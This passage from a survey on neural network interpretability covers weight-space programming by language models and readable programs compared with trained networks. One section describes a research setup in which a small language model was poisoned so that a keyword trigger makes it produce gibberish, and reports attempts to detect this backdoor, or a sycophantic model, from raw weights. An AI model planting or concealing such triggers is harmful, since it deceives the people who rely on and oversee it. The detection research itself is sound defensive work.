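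In *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, Hara and Watanabe (2026) use proofs to rule out hidden exceptions in very small networks. The networks answer questions about family trees and graphs, such as whether a person has a father or whether one point can be reached from another within six steps. Software extracts a logical formula from the trained network, proves that the network follows it on every allowed input, and then checks whether the formula is equivalent to the intended rule.

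The extraction works with ranges of values. In one network, the final number is always between −8.4355 and −8.4354 for a person with no father in the data, and between 15.3924 and 15.3925 for a person with one. The network outputs yes when this number is zero or greater, so it computes exactly the rule "someone is this person's father" for family trees of any finite size.

Hara and Watanabe trained ten networks on each of 14 tasks. They proved the result correct for 74 of the 100 networks on the main tasks and 22 of the 40 on the auxiliary tasks. Perfect test scores were more common than proofs. On the task of recognizing sisters, six of the ten networks made no errors on held-out data, but they proved the result correct for only one.

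A network and an equivalent formula give the same results but may reach them by different steps. One network for reaching a point within six steps combined two rules from earlier networks, one for two steps and one for four, in the opposite order from the intended formula. The extracted formula showed the reversed order, and the proof confirmed that it did not affect the results.

The final check requires the correct formula in advance, and the result of that check determined whether training continued. The extraction does not use the formula, so it might reveal a rule that nobody knew. But each network has at most 12 hidden units, and the method covers only a limited set of logical operations.

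### Reading the raw numbers

These methods rely on software built for one kind of network. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2, 2026) reported that a general-purpose language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could read, write and edit the weights of other networks directly, without gradient descent. The paper calls this weight-space programming. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, Astra had no special training for it.

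In the first experiment, Astra received the 17,253 weights of a small game-playing network as plain text. It had no tools and could not run the network, but it correctly identified the game as Breakout with 99% confidence. It was right about all four game networks and about three others that draw simple shapes. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) ranks this experiment among those with weaker evidence because it consists of seven correct answers on toy problems.

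The answers are also easier to find than the number of weights suggests. The network's input is a 10×10 grid with five labelled channels, such as "agent" and "moving objects". Each of these 500 inputs connects to 32 units, so 16,000 of the 17,253 weights are tied to a known cell and kind of object. *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) uses three lines of Python to compute how large the weights are at each cell and plots the results as a heatmap. The Breakout heatmap shows the paddle as a row along the bottom, and the Pac-Man heatmap shows the maze.

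*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) explains where the picture comes from. If nothing ever appears in a cell during training, the weights attached to it keep their small starting values, so the first layer records where objects have been. In the paper's repeat of the experiment, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the game in all 12 attempts. Both fell to chance when the weights were shuffled, so they were using the weights.

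Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three games that were not in the original experiment. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which the agent walks to a mole and hits it by standing still. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three attempts. It also found exactly the six holes that an earlier, briefly trained network had used. But it wrongly described the agent as collecting a mole by stepping on it. In another game, the agent is an asteroid that falls towards a spaceship while dodging its bullets. Astra described the layout well but missed that the spaceship fires the bullets, and it called the game Frogger every time.

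So far, reading weights has mostly meant reading the input layer, but one of the original experiments went further. Takehi and colleagues removed the input and output layers of three small language models and asked Astra to find the attention heads that copy earlier text. Its answers matched the heads the researchers had identified by measurement, with no false positives. Maier considers this the strongest part of the experiment and notes that Astra used a method from published interpretability research.

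A smaller model can do some of this too. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, successfully repeated one of the reading tasks on a home computer. Goworek and colleagues tried the same model 33 times per game, and it was right 38% of the time, compared with 15% on shuffled weights. A single success with a model like this is therefore weak evidence of what it can do.

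### Recognition or reading?

A language model may also recognize a familiar kind of network without working out what its weights do. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested this with Claude Opus 5.5 on image classifiers with about 125,000 weights. For those trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, Opus named the dataset with at least 90% confidence. When the weights were shuffled, Opus still guessed CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence, presumably because the input size and ten outputs fit that dataset.

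Ahmed then moved the vehicle classes to different outputs, which changes only the order of the answers. Opus correctly grouped the four vehicle outputs from the weights. But it named them from memory of the standard dataset's order, so it called the airplane output "bird".

One network classified satellite images with 99.6% accuracy, but Opus described its data as CIFAR-10 animal photos. Opus also named one output "frog", though a feature that favors that output responds most strongly to trees.

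Opus did better when it could calculate the answer. One network had stopped training after three updates, and Opus estimated the number as about three from averages stored in the network. By default, the software moves each of these averages a tenth of the way towards the latest data at every update, so about 73% of the starting value remains after three updates. Ahmed's results show that a correct name can come from somewhere other than the weights, but they don't refute Takehi and colleagues, because Ahmed ran most conditions only once and did not test Astra.

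### Writing a network is like compiling a program

Takehi and colleagues also asked Astra to fill in every weight of a game-playing network in a single reply, without running anything. On a miniature version of Breakout, Astra's network scored 517 points, while a network trained for 500 million steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, scored 25. The PPO network scored higher in Asterix, with 55 points to 53, and in Seaquest, with 89 to 53. The Breakout baseline may be weak, since Goworek and colleagues cite a score of 679 for a tuned version of PPO, though under conditions that may differ.

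The written Breakout network has little in common with a trained one. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero, and it uses only six of the 32 units in its first layer. Two of those units track the ball's direction, and the other four predict the column where it will land. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column.

Goworek and colleagues gave these weights and the game's source code to Astra and Opus 5.5 in separate sessions and asked each for an equivalent Python program. The models could analyze the weights but not run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested, so the network is not opaque in any useful sense. But the programs recovered a strategy that Astra had designed and then encoded in the weights, so the result doesn't show that a trained network would convert as easily.

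Maier noted that the original experiments left out an obvious comparison, which was to write the same strategy as ordinary code. Goworek and colleagues made that comparison with several models, changing the prompt only to ask for a program instead of weights.

| Model | Game | Score of its Python program | Score of its network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Breakout | 580 | about 31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Asterix | 301 | about 15 |
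| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | Breakout | 439 | 19 to 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Breakout | 129 | below 5 |

Astra's networks scored between half and two-thirds as high as its programs. Every model in the comparison did better with code than with networks, but the study was a three-day project with few runs per condition.

Writing weights works less well when there is no short program to encode. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that recognizes handwritten digits, but showed it no images. Astra's networks averaged 50% accuracy. Matching each image to the closest average picture of a digit gives 82%, and a trained network of the same size reaches 97%.

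Written networks can still be useful when data are scarce. In *Weight-Space Programming for Materials Science*, Alvi and Arróyave (2026) had language models use general knowledge to write small networks that predict properties of alloys and crystals. Without training on any measurements, the best model's networks produced alloy rankings that correlated with the true order at 0.64 to 0.79, compared with 0.47 to 0.62 for the best simple descriptors. For the heat capacity of crystals, the networks' ranking was perfect, but so was that of a one-line textbook formula. Alvi and Arróyave also tried to read and edit networks trained on materials data, but describe those experiments as "less successful".

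### Editing a trained language model

In the most widely reported result, Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a trained language model with about 800 million weights, better at mathematics without further training. Astra found that the model often repeats itself until it runs out of space. After an edit to 0.016% of the weights, the model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

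TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground*, a website that runs both versions of the model, illustrates the edit. Each unit in certain layers adds a fixed list of numbers, its output weights, to the model's internal state, scaled by how active the unit is. Astra found a direction in that state associated with repetition and subtracted it from the output weights of 64 units in layers 15 and 19. Like the fact edits described earlier, this is simple algebra on a few matrices.

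Finding the right piece took far more work. Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, reports that the successful attempt took 158 conversational turns, 80 runs of Python code and 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours of waiting during an outage. Astra also had practice questions and 50 requests to evaluate the model, and each request could cover hundreds of examples. It could therefore run code and test the model, unlike in the experiments where it read numbers from a page.

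Maier counts the result as hard evidence because the suspected cause also changed, with the share of answers that hit the length limit falling from 93% to 33%. The edit removed an obstacle but did not add mathematical ability. When Astra tried to improve another small model, one that rarely repeats itself, the score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7%.

Takehi and colleagues also made only one attempt for each budget. With 25 evaluations instead of 50, the MATH-500 score reached only 14.1%, so a second attempt at 50 might have ended quite differently. They did not compare the edit with ways to stop loops that take less work, such as changing how the model samples its next word. Goedecke thinks a skilled human researcher could have done the same work.

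A similar edit can teach a language model a task. Examples in a prompt shift a model's internal state in a way that helps with similar questions. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) had four frontier models edit the weights of smaller models to give them the benefit of such examples. In most runs, the editing model measured the shift and wrote it into the weights, sometimes into units that had been almost inactive. The edited models were about as accurate as models fine-tuned on the same examples, but did worse when the wording of the prompt changed.

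*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested language models on 42 tasks with networks of 2,000 to 7 billion weights. The tested models could read small networks and write working controllers, but could not yet repair language models or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one.

### Constructed weights and trained weights

Size is only part of what makes weights hard to read. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) compared small networks that a program had constructed with small networks that had learned from data. Astra was given 1,461 problems, such as repairing, compressing or merging networks, and was allowed at most 50 runs of a network and no training. It solved 83% of them, including all 478 with constructed weights. The table shows average success rates as each type of problem got harder.

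| Network | Types of problem | Easiest version | Hardest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed | 21 | 100% | 100% |
| Trained, answer does not depend on unseen data | 6 | 100% | 84% |
| Trained, answer depends on unseen data | 20 | 78% | 55% |

One kind of constructed network contained six counters, and Astra had to work out when its outputs would start to repeat. The outputs could take more than 10 trillion steps to repeat, while a single run covered only 1,024. Astra read each counter's period from the weights and calculated when all six would return to their starting positions together. For example, counters with periods of 4 and 6 do so every 12 steps. Astra solved all 20 of these problems without running a network.

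Trained weights, too, sometimes contain enough information to calculate how to edit them. In one task, Astra had to adapt a classifier of dog and cat breeds to photographs with some color values missing, without seeing any photographs. One layer of the classifier stores how much the output of each of 96 filters varied during training. From these 96 numbers, Astra worked out how the color values relate to one another, then changed the first layer to estimate the missing ones. Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 cases.

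The failures the researchers examined came from assumptions Astra did not check properly. In one task, it had to combine pairs of similar breeds into single classes by rewriting a classifier's last layer, and it averaged the weights of each pair. If a photo scores 8 for its own breed, 4 for the similar breed and 7 for an unrelated one, averaging gives the combined class a score of 6, so the unrelated breed wins. Taking the larger of each pair of weights avoids this, because the inputs to that layer are never negative and the combined score is therefore at least 8. This rule worked for eight of ten networks, while Astra's averages failed for all ten. When the researchers added a hint that the inputs are never negative, Astra found the better rule.

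Astra's successor, Astra 6.2, solved 29 of 30 problems chosen from those where Astra had done worst, while Astra had solved 13. Part of this gain is probably luck, because Astra had done unusually badly on the selected problems, having solved 59% of all the problems in the same ten tasks. Even so, 15 of these 30 problems had unseen photographs, and Astra 6.2 solved 14 of them, while Astra had solved one.

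Faro, Lopardo and colleagues found a similar jump on larger networks in *Bench the Weights* (2026). They planted two or three faults in each of 42 trained networks with 1 million to 230 million weights, by moving weights, reordering them or changing their signs. An agent then had 25 minutes and 50 runs to restore the lost performance. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, recovered 38% of it on average, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, recovered 80%. Most other models recovered between 10% and 38%.

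Agents usually found the faults but often undid a correct repair because the score had not yet improved. Gemini 4 Neon's average on nine of the problems rose from 25% to 83% when it had two hours instead of 25 minutes. The researchers had confirmed before the test that these faults had an exact repair, but a model that has learned something wrong may have no original state to restore.

### Readable to whom?

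A language model can identify or repair a network without explaining it correctly. Goworek and colleagues trained two language models with 190 million weights each and poisoned one so that a certain keyword would make it produce gibberish. Reading the weights as text, Astra picked the poisoned model in all ten attempts. It cited the unusual weights of a few rare tokens and took those tokens to be the trigger, but they were probably traces of the gibberish.

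When the poison came from extra training at the end, Astra was right in seven of ten attempts, but guessing would do that well about 17% of the time. It mostly concluded, wrongly, that the model had learned to stop early. It never found the keyword in either case. In the original experiments, Astra also failed in all four attempts to tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with its users.

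How opaque weights are therefore depends on where they came from and what the reader wants to know. The best language models can read constructed networks with up to 2.4 million weights. In trained networks with thousands to hundreds of thousands of weights, they can recover the input layout, stored statistics and some of the computation. They and human researchers have also found individual parts, such as attention heads that copy text or a direction associated with repetition, in language models with hundreds of millions of weights or more. Hayes and colleagues have not fully described even the attention heads of any model they studied.

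How much a person can understand or check depends largely on what the language model produces. A person can read the Python version of the Breakout network and compare it with the network move by move. Some of Astra's solutions to Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani's problems came with proofs that a separate program can check. Edited weights come with neither readable code nor a proof, so a person who receives only the new weights can test whether the scores have improved but still can't read the network.

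## Where do readable programs fall short of neural networks?

Learning a program from the start avoids having to interpret trained weights, but the program may perform worse than a network would have. The Breakout program that reached the maximum score is a favorable case, because Breakout has simple geometry. Tests on whole suites of tasks give a better estimate of how much performance is usually lost.

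### Fifty-seven Atari games

In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng also ran the coding agent Codex on all 57 games of a standard Atari benchmark, with six searches per game and 342 in total. Three of the six used the screen image and three used the console's memory. Each agent got the same instructions and no further help. It could not train a network or read the game's source code, and every step it played counted towards its budget, even when debugging.

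Researchers compare results across games using the human-normalized score, which is 0 for random play and 1 for a human reference player. If random play earns 10 points and the human earns 110, a score of 60 points becomes 0.5. The table gives the median over the 57 games. The baselines are two implementations of PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm used to train the Breakout and Asterix networks mentioned earlier.

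| Comparison | Programs | OpenAI Baselines PPO | CleanRL PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 million steps, programs using images | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| About 10 million steps, programs using memory | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Final scores, better input for each game | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Final scores, best single run for each game | 1.18 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

The programs improved faster at first. After a million steps they had reached 0.32 from images and 0.26 from memory, clearly above both baselines, but the networks had overtaken them by 10 million steps.

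The last two rows overstate the programs' performance, because Weng chose the better input or the best run after seeing the scores. The first baseline has a median of 0.88 in one comparison and 0.80 in the other, so gaps of a few hundredths are weak evidence of a real difference. On a typical game, a readable program performs almost as well as PPO, although PPO is a common baseline and not the strongest method for Atari.

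These figures cover only steps in the game, not the agent's computation, including reading logs, writing code and watching videos. They therefore don't show which method uses fewer resources overall.

The median also hides large differences between games. It is the 29th of 57 ranked scores, so it doesn't change with how far ahead either method is in its best games. The programs were relatively strong in Asterix, James Bond, Centipede, Bowling, Skiing and Tennis. PPO was much stronger in Atlantis, Video Pinball, Up'n Down, Assault, Road Runner and Star Gunner. Shooting games appear in both lists, so the type of game doesn't predict which method does better.

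### A memorized route

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player scores nothing until they reach a key, which requires climbing ladders and avoiding a moving skull. The program that scored 400 points is a list of 86 macro-actions, or short stretches of play, that together last 1,769 steps.

The program never reads the screen. It works because Weng turned off the random repetition of actions that some Atari tests use, and because the replay always starts from the same random seed, so the same button presses always produce the same game. If the skull were a few steps late, the player could walk into it, and the program would still go on to the next move in its list. A reader can see every move but can't tell from the code what any of them is for.

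Weng concludes that ordinary if-statements suit this game badly. A better program would need moves it can recombine and a way to recover from mistakes. Standard networks struggle too. In *PoE-World*, Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained PPO on the game for 20 million steps, and it never scored.

### Controlling fluids

Programs did better in the flow-control study by Garnier and colleagues, where the programs controlled simulated fluids with jets, heaters or moving walls. They scored higher than the best network on eight of the 13 problems and tied with it on two.

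The best result was in a turbulent channel, where the program cut drag by almost 40% and the best network cut it by about 30%. At each point on a wall, the short program takes two components of the flow's velocity, rescales them, multiplies each by a constant and adds the results. It then averages each value with its neighbours and subtracts the mean across the wall.

This study also reported the cost of the agent's work, which the Atari comparison did not. Codex cost an average of $11.90 per problem. Scores depended heavily on the choice of agent. The average normalized score on the seven smaller problems was 1.13 with Codex and 0.50 with Gemini 3 Pro.

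Some of the 13 controllers are less informative than "readable program" suggests. The one for mixing a fluid amounts to this:

```
def action(step): return 1 if (step // 42) % 2 == 0 else 2
```

One fluid controller switches between two wall movements every 42 steps and reads no sensors. A second also follows a fixed schedule. Like the Montezuma route, neither can react if the fluid behaves differently. Another controller, for a jet behind a cylinder, multiplies each sensor reading by a separate fitted weight and adds the results, as a single unit in a neural network does. A reader can see how the program uses the total, but the weights are still a list of numbers.

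More sensors did not help on the cylinder problem. When the agent could use measurements from the whole flow, its best program scored −0.333, compared with −0.124 with the original sensors and about zero for the best network. Garnier and colleagues suggest that the extra information may have enlarged the search. Images present the same difficulty on a much larger scale, because even a 32×32-pixel color photograph contains 3,072 numbers.

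### Classifying images with written code

Several of Weng's programs read images. The one for the shooter VizDoom treats patches of certain colors as enemies or supplies, which works because the game draws its objects in a few predictable colors. But Weng cannot imagine an agent using pure Python, without a neural network, to solve ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories.

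The attempts that were measured used easier images. Poesia and Sampaio (2025), in *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*, had a language model write up to 1,000 functions that each turn an image into one number. A random forest of 500 decision trees then classifies the image from those numbers. One function counts the loose ends of the strokes in a handwritten digit, because a 5 has loose ends and an 8 doesn't. The table gives accuracy in percent on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small greyscale pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

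| Method | Digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 (network) | 98.8 | 90.9 |
| ResNet-50 (network) | 98.7 | 89.5 |
| Random forest on written functions | 96.9 | 88.5 |
| Random forest on raw pixels | 95.6 | 88.3 |

The programs are nearly as accurate as the networks, but so is a forest that uses no written functions. Adding the functions lowered the error from 4.4% to 3.1% on digits and hardly changed it on clothing. The language model was at a disadvantage because it was given only the class names and no images.

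CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, is harder. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026), language models wrote the weights of image classifiers without gradient training. The classifiers are networks rather than source code, but writing them tests a related ability to state in terms of pixels what distinguishes a frog from a truck. Networks written by Claude Opus 5.5 were right 21–28% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 29.7%. Guessing gives 10%.

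A second experiment gave the language model simpler inputs. Software cut the images into patches of 6×6 pixels, sorted the patches into 128 types and counted how often each type occurred in each quarter of the image. The classifier that the language model wrote reached 29.7% accuracy using 192 images per class, while one trained by gradient descent with 45,000 labels reached 58.7%.

The written classifiers matched gradient descent with 100 labels only when a network had already processed the images. DINOv2, a pretrained vision network, helped turn each image patch into one of 256 types, and Opus 5.5 wrote a table of 2,570 numbers that scores each type for each class. The paper's explanation is that a language model can state what words and concepts mean, but the value of a filter at one pixel position has no such meaning.

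Given features from a pretrained network, code can compete with simple standard methods. In *Gradient-Free Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision Models via Agentic Coding* (2026), a coding agent adapted vision models to new classes from a few examples of each. With five images per class, it rediscovered a standard method, which averages the features of each class's examples and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average. The agent did no better than that method. But the researchers also turned the form most of its programs shared into a fixed formula, which scored higher than three standard classifiers, including the nearest-average method, in 11 of 12 comparisons. The agent's saved programs transferred poorly to other sets of images. They scored 41–49 on a measure that combines missed and wrong answers, while the agent scored 54–75 when it worked on those sets directly.

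### When no short description exists

Parity has a one-line rule that a language model can guess, but it offers no partial clues for gradient descent to follow. A photograph of a cat, by contrast, contains thousands of weak clues, such as edges and textures, but nobody can write down in a few lines how they combine. If the cat moves ten pixels to the left, most of the input numbers change but the label stays the same. Gradient descent can use weak clues directly, while a language model has to express each one as code before it can test it.

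Networks also build clues from other clues. Early layers may detect edges, and later layers combine them into shapes and parts. In Poesia and Sampaio's method, each function starts again from the raw input. They name this as a limitation that the method would have to overcome on harder problems.

One response is to write a great deal of code, but a long program loses much of the appeal of a short one. Poesia and Sampaio also had language models write functions for judging chess positions, and one model can use up to 50,000 lines of them. Reading these at ten lines a minute would take 83 hours, not counting the model's decision trees. The mathematical guarantee for short programs also becomes useless at this length. At 40 characters a line, the code contains 2 million characters. Even if such a program classified every training example correctly, guaranteeing an error below 10% would require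 about 97 million examples. Large networks have no useful guarantee of this kind either, so long programs are no worse than networks in this respect, but they lose the advantage that short programs have.

The chess results also show that the programs benefit less from more data than a neural network does. After training on 200,000 positions, the best program picked the same move as Stockfish, a leading chess engine, in 33.5% of positions, but training on more positions brought the programs almost no improvement. A network with 270 million weights matched Stockfish's move 30.3% of the time after training on 50 million positions, and 58.5% of the time when an earlier group trained it on 500 million.

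Readable programs do better on text when the answer depends on surface features that simple code can count. Poesia and Sampaio used the same method to tell human writing from AI writing and scored 98.8, against 99.0 for the best specialized detector, which uses neural language models. Two of the three most important functions measured the share of quotation marks that are curly and the share of the text inside parentheses, which happened to separate the two groups in this dataset. Choosing the right medical calculator from a patient's notes takes more understanding, and the rule learners of Kumar and colleagues were right less than a third of the time. All of these programs classify existing text, which is far easier than writing it.

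### Giving the program a list of objects

A compromise is to have one component find the objects and readable code decide what to do with them. For robots, Weng proposes small networks for perception, code for rules and safety limits, and a language model that improves the code.

*Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (Kuang, Rong and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of arrangement on three Atari games. A tool called OCAtari supplied the position, size and speed of every object, and a language model repeatedly revised a Python program that used them. The 131-line Pong program won 21 to 0 after 43 minutes of learning. The Breakout program scored 353 to PPO's 443, and the Space Invaders program scored 1,200 to PPO's 939. The researchers had written the outline of each program and gave the language model hints about strategy. A person can read in the code how the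 program uses the ball's position, but not how OCAtari found that position.

### Many small programs with weights

PoE-World, the system of Piriyakulkij and colleagues, also receives its objects from OCAtari. It predicts what happens next in a game by combining many small programs written by a language model. One program might predict that pressing LEFT on a platform gives the player a horizontal speed of −2. Each program assigns a probability to every possible outcome. The system raises each probability to the power of its program's weight, multiplies the results across programs and rescales them to add up to one. It sets the weights by gradient-based optimization and deletes programs with very low weights.

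In an invented example, the player presses LEFT next to a wall, and the speed can be −2, 0 or 2. The first program gives these speeds probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The second, which accounts for walls stopping the player, gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. If both have weight 1, multiplying their probabilities gives 0.08, 0.08 and 0.01, so moving left and stopping are equally likely. If the second program has weight 2, its probabilities are squared first, the products are 0.008, 0.064 and 0.001, and the probability of stopping rises to 88%. Both programs are easy to read, but the prediction depends just as much on their weights.

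For Montezuma's Revenge, the system learned a program of more than 4,000 lines from a demonstration of under 1,000 frames and a little further play. With a planner, it collected the key for 100 points in five of nine attempts on the original map. It did so in four of nine attempts on a rearranged map with more skulls, where the memorized route would be useless. However, the model predicted the whole next observation correctly for only 31% of random test frames.

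In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the system's code averaged −12.3. A neural network trained with PPO scored −21 after 100,000 steps but 17 after 20 million. As in chess, the network did worse than the code with little data but better with plenty.

A reader can check any single rule in PoE-World and see its weight, but has to run the thousands of lines of code to predict their combined effect. A separate problem is that the object finder, OCAtari, was unreliable. Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to repair it by hand for each game, so they tested only two.

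### A written law with fitted constants

In *VisualPatchWorld* (Bai and Xiong, 2026), a language model writes six candidate laws of motion as short programs with up to 12 named constants each. An optimizer fits the constants to recorded data, and the system keeps the program that best predicts five steps ahead on held-out recordings.

One of their tasks, Reacher, is to move the tip of a two-part arm to a target. The core of a selected program is, in condensed form:

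```
a = shoulder + gain_1 * action[0]
b = elbow + gain_2 * action[1]
x = length_1 * cos(a) + length_2 * cos(a + b)
y = length_1 * sin(a) + length_2 * sin(a + b)
```

This is the textbook formula for such an arm, and the fitted lengths were within 3% of the true 12 centimetres. A reader can inspect nearly everything here, including what each constant means. But fitting can't supply a formula that hasn't been proposed. One language model never produced the formula without help, and its program succeeded in 16.4% of attempts, the same rate as a program that predicts that nothing ever moves.

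A constant's name can also mislead. In a task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block, some programs had the wrong law for the pusher's movement, and the optimizer compensated by distorting other constants. The fitted "friction" fell as low as −0.13 in one run, which is physically impossible, and the block's mass shrank to almost nothing in another. These programs still succeeded in 80% of attempts on average. When Bai and Xiong corrected only the pusher's law, success dropped to 52%, because the other constants could no longer compensate. An engineer would notice negative friction but not a wrong value within the normal range.

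Using only images, the full system succeeded in 75.6% of attempts at the block-pushing task, which depends on contact between objects. LeWM, a neural world model with its own planner, succeeded in 96%. Averaged over all four tasks, the full system did slightly better than LeWM, with 87.6% against 85.8%.

### An error that is not in the program

The Reacher program needs the two joint angles as inputs. It succeeded in every attempt when the simulator supplied them, but the same program succeeded in 54.8% of attempts when software estimated them from camera images.

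This happened because two different arm positions can put the tip in the same place. The upper arm and forearm are each 12 centimetres long. If the upper arm points right and the forearm points up, the tip is 12 centimetres to the right of the base and 12 centimetres above it. The tip is in the same place if the upper arm points up and the forearm points right. The detector confused the yellow arm with its orange tip, and it chose the wrong bend in 76.9% of 1,000 test images.

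Suppose the arm is really in the first position, the detector reports the second, and the planner considers turning the elbow by 10 degrees. From the reported angles, the program predicts that the tip will rise by about 2 centimetres, but the tip would actually move about 2 centimetres to the left. Every line of the program is correct, so a unit test that supplies angles and checks the predicted position would pass, and a proof that the code implements the formula would succeed.

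Bai and Xiong found the fault by comparing the detector's output with the simulator's true angles. They corrected the color separation and had the detector compare both possible bends with the image. The wrong bends disappeared, and the same program again succeeded in every attempt.

This detector was ordinary code, so a programmer could at least read it and repair the faulty step. In another of their tasks, where a gripper moves a cube, the color-based detector could not estimate height, and the success rate was 50%. Bai and Xiong replaced it with a small neural network of 350,000 weights, which raised the rate to 80.8%. If that network gets the cube's position wrong in an unusual view, a programmer has no line of source code to correct, but a tester can still compare its estimates with measured positions.

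Features written as code can make a perceptual error easier to explain. Poesia and Sampaio trained a classifier on pictures of land birds and water birds, most of them shown against their usual background. It recognized every land bird in front of land but only 84% of those in front of water. For one misclassified bird, they ranked the classifier's functions by influence on the decision. According to their descriptions, the second and third functions detect vegetation, so the classifier was relying on the background instead of the bird.

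## Which interpretability goals does a learned program meet?

The written functions in Poesia and Sampaio's bird classifier helped to show what the model computes, but people who ask for an interpretable model often want to know other things too. Lipton (2016) argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas and that many papers claim it without saying which one they mean. Lipton observed that people tend to ask for it when a test score leaves out something they care about, such as whether a hiring decision is legal. The table states six goals as questions about the parity rule for three hidden positions.

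| Goal | Question about the parity rule |
|---|---|
| Faithful description | Is this text what the machine runs? |
| Simulation | Can a person work out the label of 0110100010 from it? |
| Understanding part by part | What does each line do, and what does each input stand for? |
| The learner's choice | Why did the search return this program? |
| Truth about the world | Do these three bits determine the label outside the data too? |
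| Trust in the writer | Could the system that wrote it have made a mistake or hidden something? |

### The text is the model

A learned program meets the first goal exactly, as long as the reader has all of it, including the libraries it calls and the code that prepares its inputs. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) explains why this matters. An explanation of a black box is usually a simpler model that imitates the original. It can't match the original everywhere, because then nobody would need the original. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong the other 10%, and a user can't tell which cases those are.

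Even a model that matches all of another model's predictions may not explain them correctly, because the two can use different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial product that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race mattered in the simple model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, and COMPAS may use only those. Rudin writes that interpretable models "provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model actually computes".

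Rudin also makes the practical argument that models with fewer inputs leave less room for data-entry errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person, so if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of the forms contain at least one error. A three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts new arrests equally well, and at the same error rate only 2% of its forms would contain an error.

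Rudin calls it a myth that a readable model must be less accurate. Her claim is strongest for tables whose columns have a clear meaning. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on fixed data. Larger gains came from understanding a model, finding mistakes in the data and trying again. Learned programs support her claim on tables, where they roughly matched other methods. Rudin thinks researchers can also build some interpretability into models for photographs without losing accuracy, but written code has done much worse than neural networks on photographs.

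Rudin defines an interpretable model as one with a restricted form that makes it useful to someone or fits what experts know about the subject, so being code is not enough. A black box, in Rudin's terms, is a function that is too complicated for any person to understand or that its owner keeps secret. The chess program with up to 50,000 lines of written functions is therefore a black box because of its complexity, as is a one-line rule that a company won't publish, because of its secrecy. Lipton similarly wrote that deep decision trees and unwieldy rule lists can be less transparent than compact neural networks.

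### Can a person run it by hand?

Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model and, in a reasonable time, go through every calculation behind the prediction. Both the size of the model and the amount of calculation can prevent this. A decision tree with 1,024 leaves is too big to take in at once, but if it is balanced, any one case needs only ten yes-or-no questions. The code for the Miller–Rabin primality test is short, but running it on a 100-digit number means squaring numbers of that length about 330 times, which takes over three million single-digit multiplications by long multiplication.

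Researchers have tested how well people can use sets of if-then rules. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), almost every kind of added complexity slowed readers down. Extra lines and newly defined concepts slowed them much more than repeated variables did. This matters for code because programmers often shorten a function by moving part of it into a newly named helper, which gives the reader a new concept to learn. A follow-up, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), also recorded accuracy and satisfaction, since a slow reader may still be right. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) cites evidence that complexity can affect accuracy and confidence as well as speed.

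The form of the rules also affects how easily people can use them. In *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017), students made predictions for two cases with each of five kinds of rule model. They were least accurate with the one that joined its rules by "else if". In such a model, the third rule applies only if the first two don't, so the reader has to keep the earlier conditions in mind. Students took less than half as long with the most compact model as with two of the others. However, *Visualizing Rule Sets* cites a study in which people found specific conditions more easily in if-then-else text than in trees or tables.

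Smaller models are not always clearer. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) calls the findings on size "limited and conflicting", partly because researchers measured different things. Its evidence that larger models can seem more interpretable includes a study with 100 students. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) warns that redundant rules and conditions can lead readers to misinterpret a model. The order in which rules appear also affects how people perceive them, even when it does not change the output.

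Kumar and colleagues say, citing an earlier study, that people can inspect rule sets as small as CLIPPER's. That is plausible for reading each rule, but predicting the combined effect of ten weighted rules is harder because the reader has to find all the rules that apply and add up their weights.

### A language model as the reader

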